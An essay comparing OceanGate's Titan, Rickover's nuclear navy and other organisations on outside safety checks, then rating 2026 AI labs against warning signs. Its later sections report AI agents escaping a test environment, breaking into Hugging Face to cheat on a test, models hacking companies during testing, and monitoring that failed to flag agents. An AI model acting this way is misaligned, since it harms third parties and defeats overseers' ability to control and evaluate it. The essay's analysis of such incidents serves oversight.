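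Amodei wrote in a blog post that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models and that less capable ones were "a public good". He also thought banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments. But he wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including the supply of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

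His safety argument is reasonable, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. It also suits Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and loses business when customers switch to free ones. OpenAI and Google sell closed models too and signed anyway, so commercial interest alone does not explain the difference. But both have also released open-weight models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The signatories had interests too, so their number is not good evidence that they were right.

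Declining to sign was also much less dangerous than the kinds of unilateral action that worry Bostrom and colleagues, because the other labs could still publish their letter. Amodei said where he agreed and what he would restrict, so readers could judge the disagreement. For these reasons, the refusal looks more like principle than contempt for the other labs.

A firm that thinks itself exceptional may take being alone in its position as a sign that it is right. It expects others to be less principled, so it sees little reason to reconsider when they disagree. A firm can resist this by asking whether it would take the same position if a rival had proposed it first, and whether it still joins rivals when it agrees with them.

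Axios reports that Anthropic did join them that same week, taking part in a petition with more than 1,100 AI employees, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Refusing to sign a letter does little harm, but pacing can't work without other labs. By then Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon and the White House. When officials there flagged a security flaw that summer, the company disputed how serious it was, and export controls then forced its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic may have been right in each dispute, but it may also have made it harder to win the agreement on pacing that it says it wants.

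## Why some mission-driven organizations accept outside checks and others refuse them

Some organizations with a very high opinion of themselves have held themselves to unusually strict standards, even though an organization that thinks outsiders are less capable or less principled than itself has little reason to let them inspect its work. OceanGate, a private company that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, and the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program both thought their work was special. This belief led OceanGate to avoid inspection and the Navy program to inspect more.

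### OceanGate and the rules for submersibles

Stockton Rush, OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive, wanted to make deep dives cheap enough to sell. Deep-diving submersibles normally have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. But a sphere usually holds no more than three people. OceanGate's Titan had a carbon-fiber cylinder with titanium ends. It held five people and weighed less, so it was cheaper to transport. A place on a *Titanic* dive cost most customers $105,129 in 2021 and $250,000 in 2022 and 2023.

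Operators can have a submersible classed by an independent society, which checks its design and construction against published standards. OceanGate (2019) explained in a blog post why it had not had the Titan classed. It said that classification societies often took years to approve new ideas, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before testing it was "anathema to rapid innovation". It cited SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic as companies that relied on their own experts.

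OceanGate was right that the official rules were out of date. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), the Coast Guard had not updated its guidance on submersibles since 1993, had no specialists in them, and certified passenger submersibles only to 150 feet. But the classification societies, which are private bodies, had their own expertise. Patrick Lahey, who runs the submersible maker Triton, told a House committee that they would have rejected the Titan because its hull material weakened with normal use. Lahey sells submersibles that meet the societies' standards, so he had an interest in defending them, but many others in the industry shared his concern. More than 20 of them supported a March 2018 letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. The letter, drafted in the name of the Marine Technology Society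 (2018) but never formally sent by it, attributed the industry's good safety record over 40 years partly to shared standards.

OceanGate had cooperated with inspectors at first. A classification society classed its first submersible, the Antipodes, and the Coast Guard let the company operate it as a research vessel, a category exempt from most passenger rules. When Coast Guard officials objected to paying passengers, OceanGate began calling its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", and sent some of their payments through a non-profit foundation. It asked about registering the Titan in the Bahamas but dropped the idea after learning the Bahamas required classing. It never registered the Titan anywhere, and took customers to the *Titanic* in international waters. A Coast Guard reservist on OceanGate's staff testified that when Rush was warned the dives would be illegal,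 he said he would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard ever confronted him.

This history suggests that OceanGate's contempt for regulators came partly from its business needs. It accepted checks until they stopped it from selling dives, and only then argued that innovators should not have to wait for approval.

### What happened to employees who objected

In January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations, an experienced submersible pilot, inspected the first Titan and listed 26 items that needed correction or attention. He wanted more tests of the hull before anyone dived in it. At a meeting the next day, Rush said he had hired the director for his careful approach to safety, but that it was now "fundamentally opposite" to the approach Rush wanted. Rush also said he would not force anyone to join his "religion". OceanGate fired the director four days later.

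The director complained to the federal workplace safety regulator that this was retaliation, and OceanGate sued him. The regulator had a backlog and never started its investigation. He withdrew the complaint in December. The Coast Guard's board of investigation called this a missed opportunity for the government to intervene early.

Rush was just as dismissive of outsiders. When Rob McCallum, who runs an expedition company, urged him to have the Titan classed, Rush replied that he was tired of people in the industry who "try to use a safety argument to stop innovation" (Fortune, 2023).

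Rush did not override every objection, though. In April 2019 he took three other people to 3,760 meters in the first hull, and they heard cracking sounds. One passenger, who owned a submersible himself, compared the sounds to gunshots and warned Rush that part of the hull might be breaking down. OceanGate's director of engineering then refused to approve that summer's *Titanic* dives, so Rush scheduled more tests. Before one of these tests, a pilot found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate retired the hull after trials in a pressure chamber confirmed that it could not go deep again.

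So an internal check had probably saved lives. But OceanGate told customers that it had canceled the dives because the support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack. It also fired the director of engineering. He testified that Rush told him two board members thought he should have known the hull would fail, so either he or Rush had to leave, and "It's not going to be me".

### The warning after Dive 80

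The replacement hull went through four tests in a pressure chamber and 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 meters, before it took customers to the *Titanic* in 2021. Rush relied on a monitoring system to keep them safe. Acoustic sensors picked up the sound of breaking fibers, and strain gauges measured how the hull deformed under pressure. Rush said the system would give ample warning of a failure, but nobody had checked this by testing a full-size hull until it broke.

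On July 15, 2022, as the Titan neared the surface at the end of its 80th dive, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The Coast Guard's board concluded that layers of the hull's carbon fiber had separated. Until then, the strain measured by one key group of gauges had risen in a straight line with depth. On the next three dives, it no longer did so in the first 500 meters, which meant the hull had changed.

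OceanGate had the data to see this, but its staff plotted strain against time instead of depth, which hid the change. The then director of engineering noticed a shift in a few readings and told Rush, who decided the Titan had merely moved in its frame. The staff looked over the small part of the hull they could see, and the Titan dived again four days later. When a contractor raised passengers' worries about the bang along with other safety concerns, one of OceanGate's directors told her she lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early.

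That director of engineering left in early 2023 because he thought OceanGate was compromising safety too much, and Rush did not replace him. The Titan had spent months outdoors in a Canadian parking lot, where it repeatedly froze and thawed, after OceanGate did not take up an offer of a protective cover for $1,750. On June 18, 2023, it imploded at a depth of 3,346 meters, killing Rush and the four other people aboard.

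### What the investigators concluded

The Coast Guard's board found that OceanGate had designed and tested the hull badly, never worked out how many dives it could withstand, and kept using it after incidents that had probably damaged it. Manufacturing flaws had also weakened the hull. The board named the company's treatment of its staff as a primary cause, because the threat of dismissal discouraged people from raising safety concerns. It listed financial pressure and weak regulation as contributing factors.

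Other investigators largely agreed. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* adds that power dynamics and social and psychological factors hindered OceanGate's handling of risk. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board also found that OceanGate had ignored signs of damage. The two American investigations collected evidence together, so their findings are not fully independent.

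OceanGate's shortage of money explains much of this. It spent customers' payments as they arrived and could not afford refunds, and by 2023 it was asking employees to go without pay temporarily. But Rush probably would not have piloted the Titan himself if he had expected it to fail, and he had fired the director of marine operations five years before the company asked employees to forgo pay. The investigating board also blamed his overconfidence, which influenced the people around him. One of them, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral on OceanGate's board of directors, called Rush "a hero" and could not recall any director opposing a plan.

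### Rickover's nuclear navy

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program from 1949 to 1982. In 1955 it sent the first nuclear-powered submarine, the *Nautilus*, to sea. Rickover was at least as sure as Rush that his work was exceptional, but he concluded that it needed unusually strict discipline. A reactor accident could kill a crew, contaminate a harbor and turn the public against nuclear ships.

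The U.S. Naval Institute says that careful selection and training of people set Rickover's nuclear Navy program apart. Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself, and his representatives at shipyards reported to him, not to the shipyards' managers. Yang, in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, emphasizes that Rickover's organization combined technical competence with authority. OceanGate had complained that outside inspectors would need educating, and Rickover dealt with the same problem by educating them. The Navy says its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident.

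The program also looked for lessons elsewhere. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island civilian power plant, Rickover pointed out that naval reactors differed significantly from civilian ones, but said he still wanted to see whether he could learn from it. Rush also stressed how different his vessel was, but he used this as a reason to disregard what the rest of the industry had learned.

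But Rickover's program is only a partial example of accepting outside checks. An independent committee on reactor safety reviewed its designs, but the program wrote and enforced most of its own standards. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which made it hard for either to control him, and allies in Congress helped him stay decades past the usual retirement age. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting more than $60,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built its submarines.

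The loss of the submarine *Thresher* in April 1963, with 129 people aboard, is better evidence that the standards mattered. Investigators thought that a pipe had probably burst outside the reactor system, in a part of the ship that Rickover's rules did not cover, and that the reactor had then shut down. Rickover told Congress to blame the way the Navy designed, built and inspected its ships, rather than a single faulty joint. The Navy then created SUBSAFE, which requires documented proof that the parts keeping water out of a submarine meet the program's standards. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has since lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. That record is impressive, although other improvements in submarines must explain some of it.

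### Practices of high-reliability organizations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in Berkeley began studying organizations that ran dangerous operations with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed this research into five practices in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), and OceanGate did badly on all five.

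| Practice | OceanGate | Naval reactor program |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for small failures | Logged anomalies but never canceled a dive because of them | Captains wrote to Rickover about minor faults |
| Resisting simple explanations | Rush attributed the bang to the frame | Rickover would not blame the *Thresher* on one joint |
| Watching daily operations | Three of eight acoustic sensors recorded nothing for a season | Resident inspectors reported to headquarters |
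| Preparing to recover | No rescue vehicle at the dive site | Crews drilled for reactor faults |
| Deferring to expertise | Rush overruled the person directing the dive | Engineers could stop a shipyard's work |

OceanGate's manual gave a mission director the power to cancel or change a dive. On a July 2021 dive to about 3,800 meters, the Titan could not drop the weights it needed to shed before rising. The mission director repeatedly told the crew to release the whole weight tray. Rush refused because there was no spare, and planned to wait on the seabed for up to 24 hours until corroding metal parts released other weights. The crew eventually shook the weights loose.

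On an aircraft carrier, by contrast, even a junior sailor can stop flights. On the *Carl Vinson*, a seaman once reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The crew sent the planes already in the air to bases on shore until the tool was found. The next day, the seaman's commanders praised him at a ceremony.

This research has a selection problem because it studied organizations that already had good safety records. Organizations with bad records may follow some of the same practices, and a good record may be partly due to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found many near-accidents in the American nuclear weapons system, which had looked very reliable from outside. In a later, more direct test, Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed nurses in 125 hospital units. Units where nurses reported more of these practices had fewer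 medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. This is only a correlation, but the researchers did not select the units for their good records.

### The Tylenol recall

In the fall of 1982, seven people near Chicago died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had laced with cyanide. Its maker, Johnson & Johnson, warned the public, stopped advertising, and recalled about 31 million bottles worth more than $100 million. It brought Tylenol back in tamper-resistant packaging and regained most of its market share within about a year. James Burke, the chief executive, credited the company's credo, a 1943 statement that puts the people who use its products ahead of its shareholders. He had spent years asking managers to debate the credo and either commit to it or change it.

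The credo may well have helped managers agree quickly, but they also had other reasons to act. The deaths were already national news, so the company could not have hidden them. The company had not poisoned anyone, so it could recall the capsules without admitting guilt. Tylenol was also one of its most profitable products, and customers' trust was worth far more than the recalled bottles.

Johnson & Johnson has not always behaved like this. It went on selling Tylenol capsules until cyanide in one killed another woman in 1986. In 2009, rather than announce a recall, its subsidiary McNeil used contractors who posed as customers to buy up defective packets of the painkiller Motrin. In 2015, McNeil pleaded guilty to selling children's medicines that did not meet manufacturing standards, after it found metal particles in some of them. The company still had its credo throughout. These episodes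 differed from the 1982 case mainly because the company was at fault and the public did not yet know.

### Corporate purpose and financial performance

*Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (2019), by Claudine Gartenberg, Andrea Prat and George Serafeim, found that a strong sense of purpose alone did not predict better financial results, although business writers often cite the Tylenol recall as proof that purpose pays. The study used about 500,000 employees' answers to a survey about their American employers. Companies did better later only if employees reported a strong purpose and also thought that management made its expectations and direction clear. The beliefs of middle managers and professional staff accounted for this result, not those of senior executives.

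In a later study of about 1.5 million employees, Gartenberg and Serafeim found that people at public companies reported a weaker sense of purpose than people at private ones. Neither study measured safety, so neither shows whether purpose makes a firm more careful. But the first suggests that asking a chief executive about the mission reveals less than asking the managers who have to carry it out.

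### When it pays to break things

At a 2022 technology conference, Rush said, "If you're not breaking things, you're not innovating," according to IMarEST's *Titan tragedy investigation set to change industry*. SpaceX has shown that this can be good advice. Its first three rockets failed to reach orbit between 2006 and 2008, and the fourth succeeded. It then tried to land its larger Falcon 9 boosters after they had launched customers' cargo. Many early attempts ended in a crash, but other companies threw their boosters away after launch, so SpaceX lost little and learned a lot. It made its first successful landing in December 2015, and reusing boosters has since made its launches much cheaper.

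These failures were visible, cheap and survivable. Engineers knew at once that a booster had crashed, and they usually had data showing why. Nobody was aboard. The Titan carried people, its damage was hidden between layers of carbon fiber, and the company had only one working hull. Safe dives could not make up for this. If a vessel has the same chance of failing on every dive and completes ten safely, that chance could still be as high as 26%, because a vessel that dangerous would survive ten dives about 5% of the time. If each dive weakens the hull, a safe record is even weaker evidence that the next dive will be safe.

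SpaceX followed different rules for flights with people aboard. In 2019 an empty Dragon capsule exploded during a ground test, and SpaceX redesigned the valves involved. NASA, the customer, reviewed the capsule in detail before letting two astronauts fly in it in 2020. SpaceX was therefore a bad precedent for carrying passengers without an outside check. Virgin Galactic was also a bad precedent, because its spaceplane had broken up on a test flight in 2014, killing the copilot.

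SpaceX has not always respected outside checks either. In December 2020 it launched a prototype of its Starship rocket although the Federal Aviation Administration had refused to waive a limit on the risk to the public. In January 2025 another Starship broke up and dropped debris near the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to change course. The company could easily survive that failure, but it was not the only one at risk. (Its employees also bore risks, as its injury record shows.)

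### Who could say no

These cases differ most clearly in whether anyone had the power to stop the work. Congress could have cut Rickover's funding, and NASA could have kept its astronauts off the Dragon. At OceanGate, the first director of engineering had that power in 2019, but by 2023 nobody did. Money also matters, since the Navy and Johnson & Johnson could afford delays and recalls that would have ruined OceanGate. A leader's willingness to share the danger does not separate the cases, since Rush piloted the Titan and Rickover went on the first sea trials of almost every nuclear submarine.

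The filmmaker James Cameron does not fit this explanation well. In March 2012 he dived alone to the bottom of the Mariana Trench, almost 11 kilometers down, and returned safely. Like Rush, he had refused to have his submersible classed by a classification society, and nobody outside his project had to approve the dive. But Cameron sat in a steel sphere that his team had tested in a pressure chamber, and he made only one dive to that depth, so the hull did not have to withstand that pressure repeatedly.

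Cameron also risked only his own life, and said after the Titan's loss that he would not have carried passengers in an unclassed vessel. OceanGate's customers signed waivers that called the Titan experimental, so they had been told of some danger. But the company hid the crack in the first hull from them and included that hull's 49 dives in the Titan's record, so they could not judge how large the danger was.

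## Warning signs, and how far AI labs show them

The Coast Guard investigated OceanGate after the Titan had imploded, when it could demand the company's records and already knew the outcome. People trying to judge an AI lab today have neither advantage, so they need signs that are visible to the public, and they need to decide in advance what evidence would count against each one.

### Six signs

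The cases described so far suggest six signs that a firm's belief in itself has become dangerous.

| Sign | What to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' risk estimates drift from specialists' | The two groups give very different answers to the same question | Both groups' estimates move together after new test results |
| Commitments loosen when they begin to bind | The firm relaxes a rule just as it would have stopped a launch | The firm keeps a rule that costs it a launch |
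| Decisions rest on rivals being worse | Leaders' main reason is that someone worse would do it otherwise | The firm has measured the difference, or would decide the same way if rivals were equally careful |
| Dissenters leave or fall silent | Safety staff leave faster than other staff, or objections stop | Critics stay, and sometimes win |
| Managers dismiss outside data | They attack the source or reinterpret the result before checking it | They publish the bad result and change something because of it |
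| Nobody names a result that would change the firm's view of itself | The firm's claim to be more careful has no test attached | The firm has written down a test that outsiders can check |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Firms often revise their rules because the first version was badly written, so the timing of a change matters more than the change itself. A lab that calls its rivals worse may be right. Simply counting loosened commitments would also favor the labs that made the fewest.

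The last sign is easy to miss because it is an omission. The firm has not said what evidence would change its view of itself. Labs publish thresholds, but these usually concern their models. For example, a lab might promise to add safeguards once a model can help someone make a weapon. To test its view of itself, a lab could promise to stop citing its greater care as a reason to move fast if outside testers found its models no safer than a competitor's two years in a row.

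### Why signs drawn from failures mislead

Investigators found most of these signs by studying organizations that had failed. Such studies can show how often failing firms have a sign, but not how often sound firms have it too. Suppose that 10% of firms eventually fail badly, and that 80% of the failing firms and 50% of the sound ones show a particular sign. These figures are invented, but they show the problem. Among 1,000 firms:

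| | Show the sign | Do not show it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 firms that fail | 80 | 20 |
| 900 sound firms | 450 | 450 |

Of the 530 firms that show the sign, 80 fail. Seeing the sign therefore raises the estimated chance of failure only from 10% to about 15%, and not seeing it lowers the estimate to about 4%. An investigator who studied only the 100 failures would find the sign in 80 of them and might think it was close to proof that a firm will fail.

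Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Six independent signs of this strength would raise the chance of failure to about 65%. But a shortage of money alone may lead a firm to loosen its commitments, lose its careful staff and dismiss bad data. If the six signs always appeared together, seeing all of them would be no stronger evidence than seeing one.

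A warning sign is much more useful if few sound firms show it. If 40% of failing firms showed a sign but only 5% of sound ones did, seeing it would raise the chance of failure from 10% to 47%. Firing the person who stopped a dangerous dive may be such a sign, although nobody has counted how often sound firms do similar things.

AI labs also have no equivalent of the 10% starting figure, because no lab has yet caused a catastrophe and so there is no record of failures from which to estimate how common they are. A sign that every lab shows can't help anyone choose between labs, though it may still be evidence about the industry as a whole.

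### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of the labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, and the scores run from 0 to 4. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the scores of the three leaders, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives the score of Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

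| Lab | Score | Reviewers' praise | Reviewers' criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Best in five of six areas, including transparency | Retreated from its pause commitment; thresholds are not numerical |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | Strong testing by outsiders | Leaders can override its safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | Safety framework now covers internal use of models | Unclear who, apart from executives, can halt a deployment |
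| xAI | 0.65 (F) | None | No evidence of a meaningful safety team |

These grades only modestly support Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, and no company scored above C− on existential safety, which concerns the risk of losing control of AI altogether. The index measures policies and disclosure more than outcomes. It also does not measure exceptionalism, so a lab could score well while greatly overrating itself.

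### Risk estimates and dissent in the labs

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some employees think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees of frontier labs said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

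This resembles the NASA case, but the evidence is much weaker. Feynman had managers' and engineers' estimates of the same risk, which differed by a factor of about 1,000. Nobody has published comparable figures from an AI lab. The sources in the AI case were anonymous, and those who worried most had the strongest reason to talk to a reporter. A lab could settle the matter fairly easily by asking its executives and safety staff the same question in an anonymous survey and publishing both groups' answers.

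The leaders' public risk estimates are also far higher than those of NASA's managers. In 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei sounded calmer a year later. So8res reports that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans, the closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He may still have had the same number in mind.

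Executives have also publicly moved closer to their employees' views. More than 1,100 AI employees had signed the July letter on pacing, and by September Amodei had published an essay calling for it too. When OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits in November, Altman called it "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". The mismatch between executives' warnings and their actions is clearest at xAI. Its founder gives one of the higher estimates of the danger, but the index's reviewers could not find the company's safety team.

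The letter is good evidence that employees at the labs still voice dissent, since people signed it while working there. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". But he was agreeing with his chief executive, which is easier than contradicting him, and the people who told Mills that executives were out of touch did so anonymously.

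Departures are harder to interpret, because large companies lose people every month and nobody has shown that safety staff leave the labs faster than other staff do. Two people who left did show that they were serious. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, according to Alexander. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI stopped using these non-disparagement agreements after they became public in 2024. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements and said that summer that it was removing them.

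Departures can also make a lab look more united without changing anyone's mind. If 20 of 100 employees have serious doubts and half of those 20 leave, the share of doubters falls from 20% to 11%.

How leaders describe a departure may be more informative than the departure itself. So8res reports that Amodei told Cooper that Coxon was not mainly expressing concerns about Anthropic, and that Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. One television answer is weak evidence, but a leader who recasts a critic's objection as one about other companies roughly fits this warning sign.

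Google DeepMind employees objected to military contracts in a 2024 letter, but in 2025 Google still dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons. The silence of xAI's employees is hard to interpret, because the company has few safety staff and so few people likely to object.

### Promises, rivals and outside evidence

The evidence that labs loosen their commitments is stronger. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable alternative. xAI did not retreat in this way, but it deserves no credit for that, because the reviewers found no procedure there linking a crossed threshold to release decisions.

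There is also evidence that AI labs do not always put speed first. OpenAI paused training in September for the second time in three months after its AI agents escaped a test environment, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. However, an escape that is about to become public gives any company a reason to pause. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

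All four labs have justified decisions by pointing to less careful rivals. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote such comparisons into their safety policies, and in 2023 Musk presented his planned AI as a safer alternative to OpenAI's. Anthropic was the most blunt, saying after the White House's accord with AI companies that "you can't do safety from second place". But such a comparison is a warning sign only if nobody has checked it. CA23, who criticizes most of Anthropic's strategy, counts it in the company's favor that its models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. Outsiders can measure that, but it is harder to find out whether Anthropic would also handle a much more powerful system better.

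Labs vary a lot in how they treat unwelcome evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test, and Anthropic's models hacked three companies during testing. Gioino reports that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards and that Anthropic had run its models without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Switching off some safeguards makes sense in such a test, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which only records what the model does.

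Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, concluded that the safety tests labs publish may not reflect how they use their models internally. He told reporters, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." Still, both companies admitted that the safeguards were off, and OpenAI published a technical report showing that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents. OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder had also just written a paper with Chan on the dangers of AI that speeds up its own development. These actions suggest that the companies don't simply dismiss outsiders.

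Anthropic came closer to dismissing the evidence when it told Congress that a misconfiguration explained its incidents better than any fault in its models' goals. According to Mowshowitz, it later backed away from this claim. The explanation may have been partly right, but it let the company avoid asking why its models had hacked anyone.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which it published weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a pledge, and the company said it was meeting its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. xAI also provided the clearest case of dismissal at any of the four labs. In January 2026, when reporters asked about sexualized images that Grok was making of real people, xAI replied with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies". The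 complaints still had some effect, because xAI restricted the feature within weeks.

None of the four labs appears to have named a result that would make it doubt its own fitness. The index's reviewers asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for measurable thresholds even for their models. Anthropic's original pause commitment came closest to a test of the lab itself, because it meant, in effect, that a lab should stop if its safeguards could not keep up.

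### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026 Anthropic's critics and its chief executive argued over the company's record, item by item. *Politico* had published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than a competing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the bill, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI responded by asking what kind of company Anthropic was.

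Calvin listed nine things, which Mowshowitz reprints. Four were about speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Two were about policy: Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitment and written a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. The other three were the letter to Congress about the hacking incidents, the remark about second place, and the draft bill.

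Amodei answered by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made people safer. They included supporting California's AI safety law, filtering biological questions very strictly, holding back its Mythos-class models, refusing the Pentagon's terms, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He called Calvin's first four items ordinary business and defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the last three better.

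Both lists are largely accurate, and each fits a simple explanation. One is that Anthropic puts safety first and needs a leading position to promote it. The other is that it puts its leading position first and pursues safety when the sacrifice is tolerable. Choosing between these explanations requires looking at decisions in which safety conflicted with staying ahead.

| Item | Who cited it | Which story it supports |
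|---|---|---|
| Chips, computing power and automated research | Calvin | Neither, because both stories require a leading lab |
| Giving away 5% of its stock | Amodei | Neither, because it costs shareholders money but does not slow the company |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies | Amodei | Neither, because it costs revenue but also hinders competitors |
| Holding back Mythos | Amodei | Safety first, though less than it seems |
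| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Amodei | Safety first, since the threatened ban could have cut off its chips |
| Dropping the pause commitment | Calvin | Lead first, because the rule could have forced it to fall behind |
| The draft bill | Calvin | Lead first, with some doubt |

Anthropic gave up sales and part of its lead by holding back Mythos. But a lab can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one, so delaying a release does not necessarily delay development. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The later delay to training is stronger evidence, because it slowed development itself.

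The draft bill is informative because Anthropic wrote it for a few congressional offices and didn't expect the public to read it. A company that only wanted to look responsible would be strict in public and lenient in private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints Cimino's defense of the bill. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress would not pass any law unless it limited regulation elsewhere, that the bill's risk thresholds came from California's law, and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz replied that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterward, as it already does in practice, and that Anthropic seemed to be protecting its business. Cimino's points about Congress are plausible, but they don't explain why a company that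 wants outside authority over AI would make that authority hard to use.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the bill within days. The promise counts against the charge that Anthropic ignores outsiders, though the company made it only after the bill leaked.

Calvin also proposed a useful test. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have denounced them as proof of greed. He is probably right about some of the nine. But a fair test would also imagine OpenAI doing the things that count in Anthropic's favor. If OpenAI had refused a Pentagon ultimatum and held back its best model for four months, Anthropic's critics would have had to give OpenAI credit.

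The warning signs that help tell firms apart give mixed evidence about Anthropic. They fit a company that will accept a delay of some months or a serious fight with a customer, but not a rule that could force it to fall behind. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that a lab can be the best available and still not be good enough. Anthropic's faults are better known partly because its claims have invited more scrutiny, and nobody has drawn up lists this detailed for Google DeepMind or xAI.

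### Is the safety image marketing?

Some critics think looking for sincere mistakes is too generous. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in response to Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, charges that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze.

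The signatories agree on little else. They include leaders of PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier development, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting to speed it up. Some work for Anthropic's competitors. The breadth of the coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but its members may distrust it for different reasons. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, also signed, a few months after their own index ranked Anthropic first. Signing was consistent with that ranking, because Anthropic's grade was only a C+.

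Alexander had argued the opposite case in October, against people who think the labs' warnings are a plot to raise their share prices, distract from present harms or get competitors banned. He pointed out that researchers with no stake in the labs are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with him, began issuing warnings the same year. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who suggested that competing labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race.

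This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere. He was already worrying about AI in 2013, which is unlikely if his aim was to promote an AI company in 2026. His calm answer to Cooper does not fit the marketing theory well either, since someone using fear to sell a product would have said yes.

But Alexander mostly defends the belief that AI is dangerous, which makes the work important, while the statement disputes Anthropic's claim to be the right company to do it. His evidence gives little support to Anthropic's claim. Several of the people he cites as proof that the worry is real, including Coxon and Kokotajlo, left their labs because they did not trust those labs to handle the danger. A company can also use a sincere belief as a brand, as most hospitals do when they advertise their care for patients.

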